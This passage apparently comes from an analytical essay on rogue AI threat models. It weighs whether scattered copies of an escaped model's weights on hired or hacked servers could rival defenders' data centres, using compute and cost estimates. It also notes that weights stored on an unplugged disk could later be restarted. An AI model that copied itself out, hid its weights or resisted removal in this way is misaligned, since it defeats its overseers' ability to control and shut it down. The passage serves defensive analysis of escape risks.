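The usual reply is that scattered copies are also slower, poorer and easier to outcompete. A 10-kilowatt server with eight H100s does not have enough memory for a model the size of Kimi K3, so each copy would have to be a smaller model or share its work with servers elsewhere. By the earlier estimates, the 100 MW site could train a model the size of Grok 4 in two months. The scattered servers would need about a year and a half, even if slow connections never delayed them. Renting them would cost roughly $5 million to $8 million a day.

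Vermeer makes a similar point in favor of the hunter/killer AI. A rogue AI might have to scrounge computing power from hacked machines while their owners tried to remove it, whereas the defenders' AI could have whole data centers to itself. That advantage might make up for the restrictions that keep the defenders' AI under control.

Defenders therefore have a good chance of keeping the scattered copies weak without removing them all. They would have to continue the effort for a long time, though, because a copy of the weights on an unplugged disk uses no electricity and could start running again years later on cheaper, more powerful hardware.
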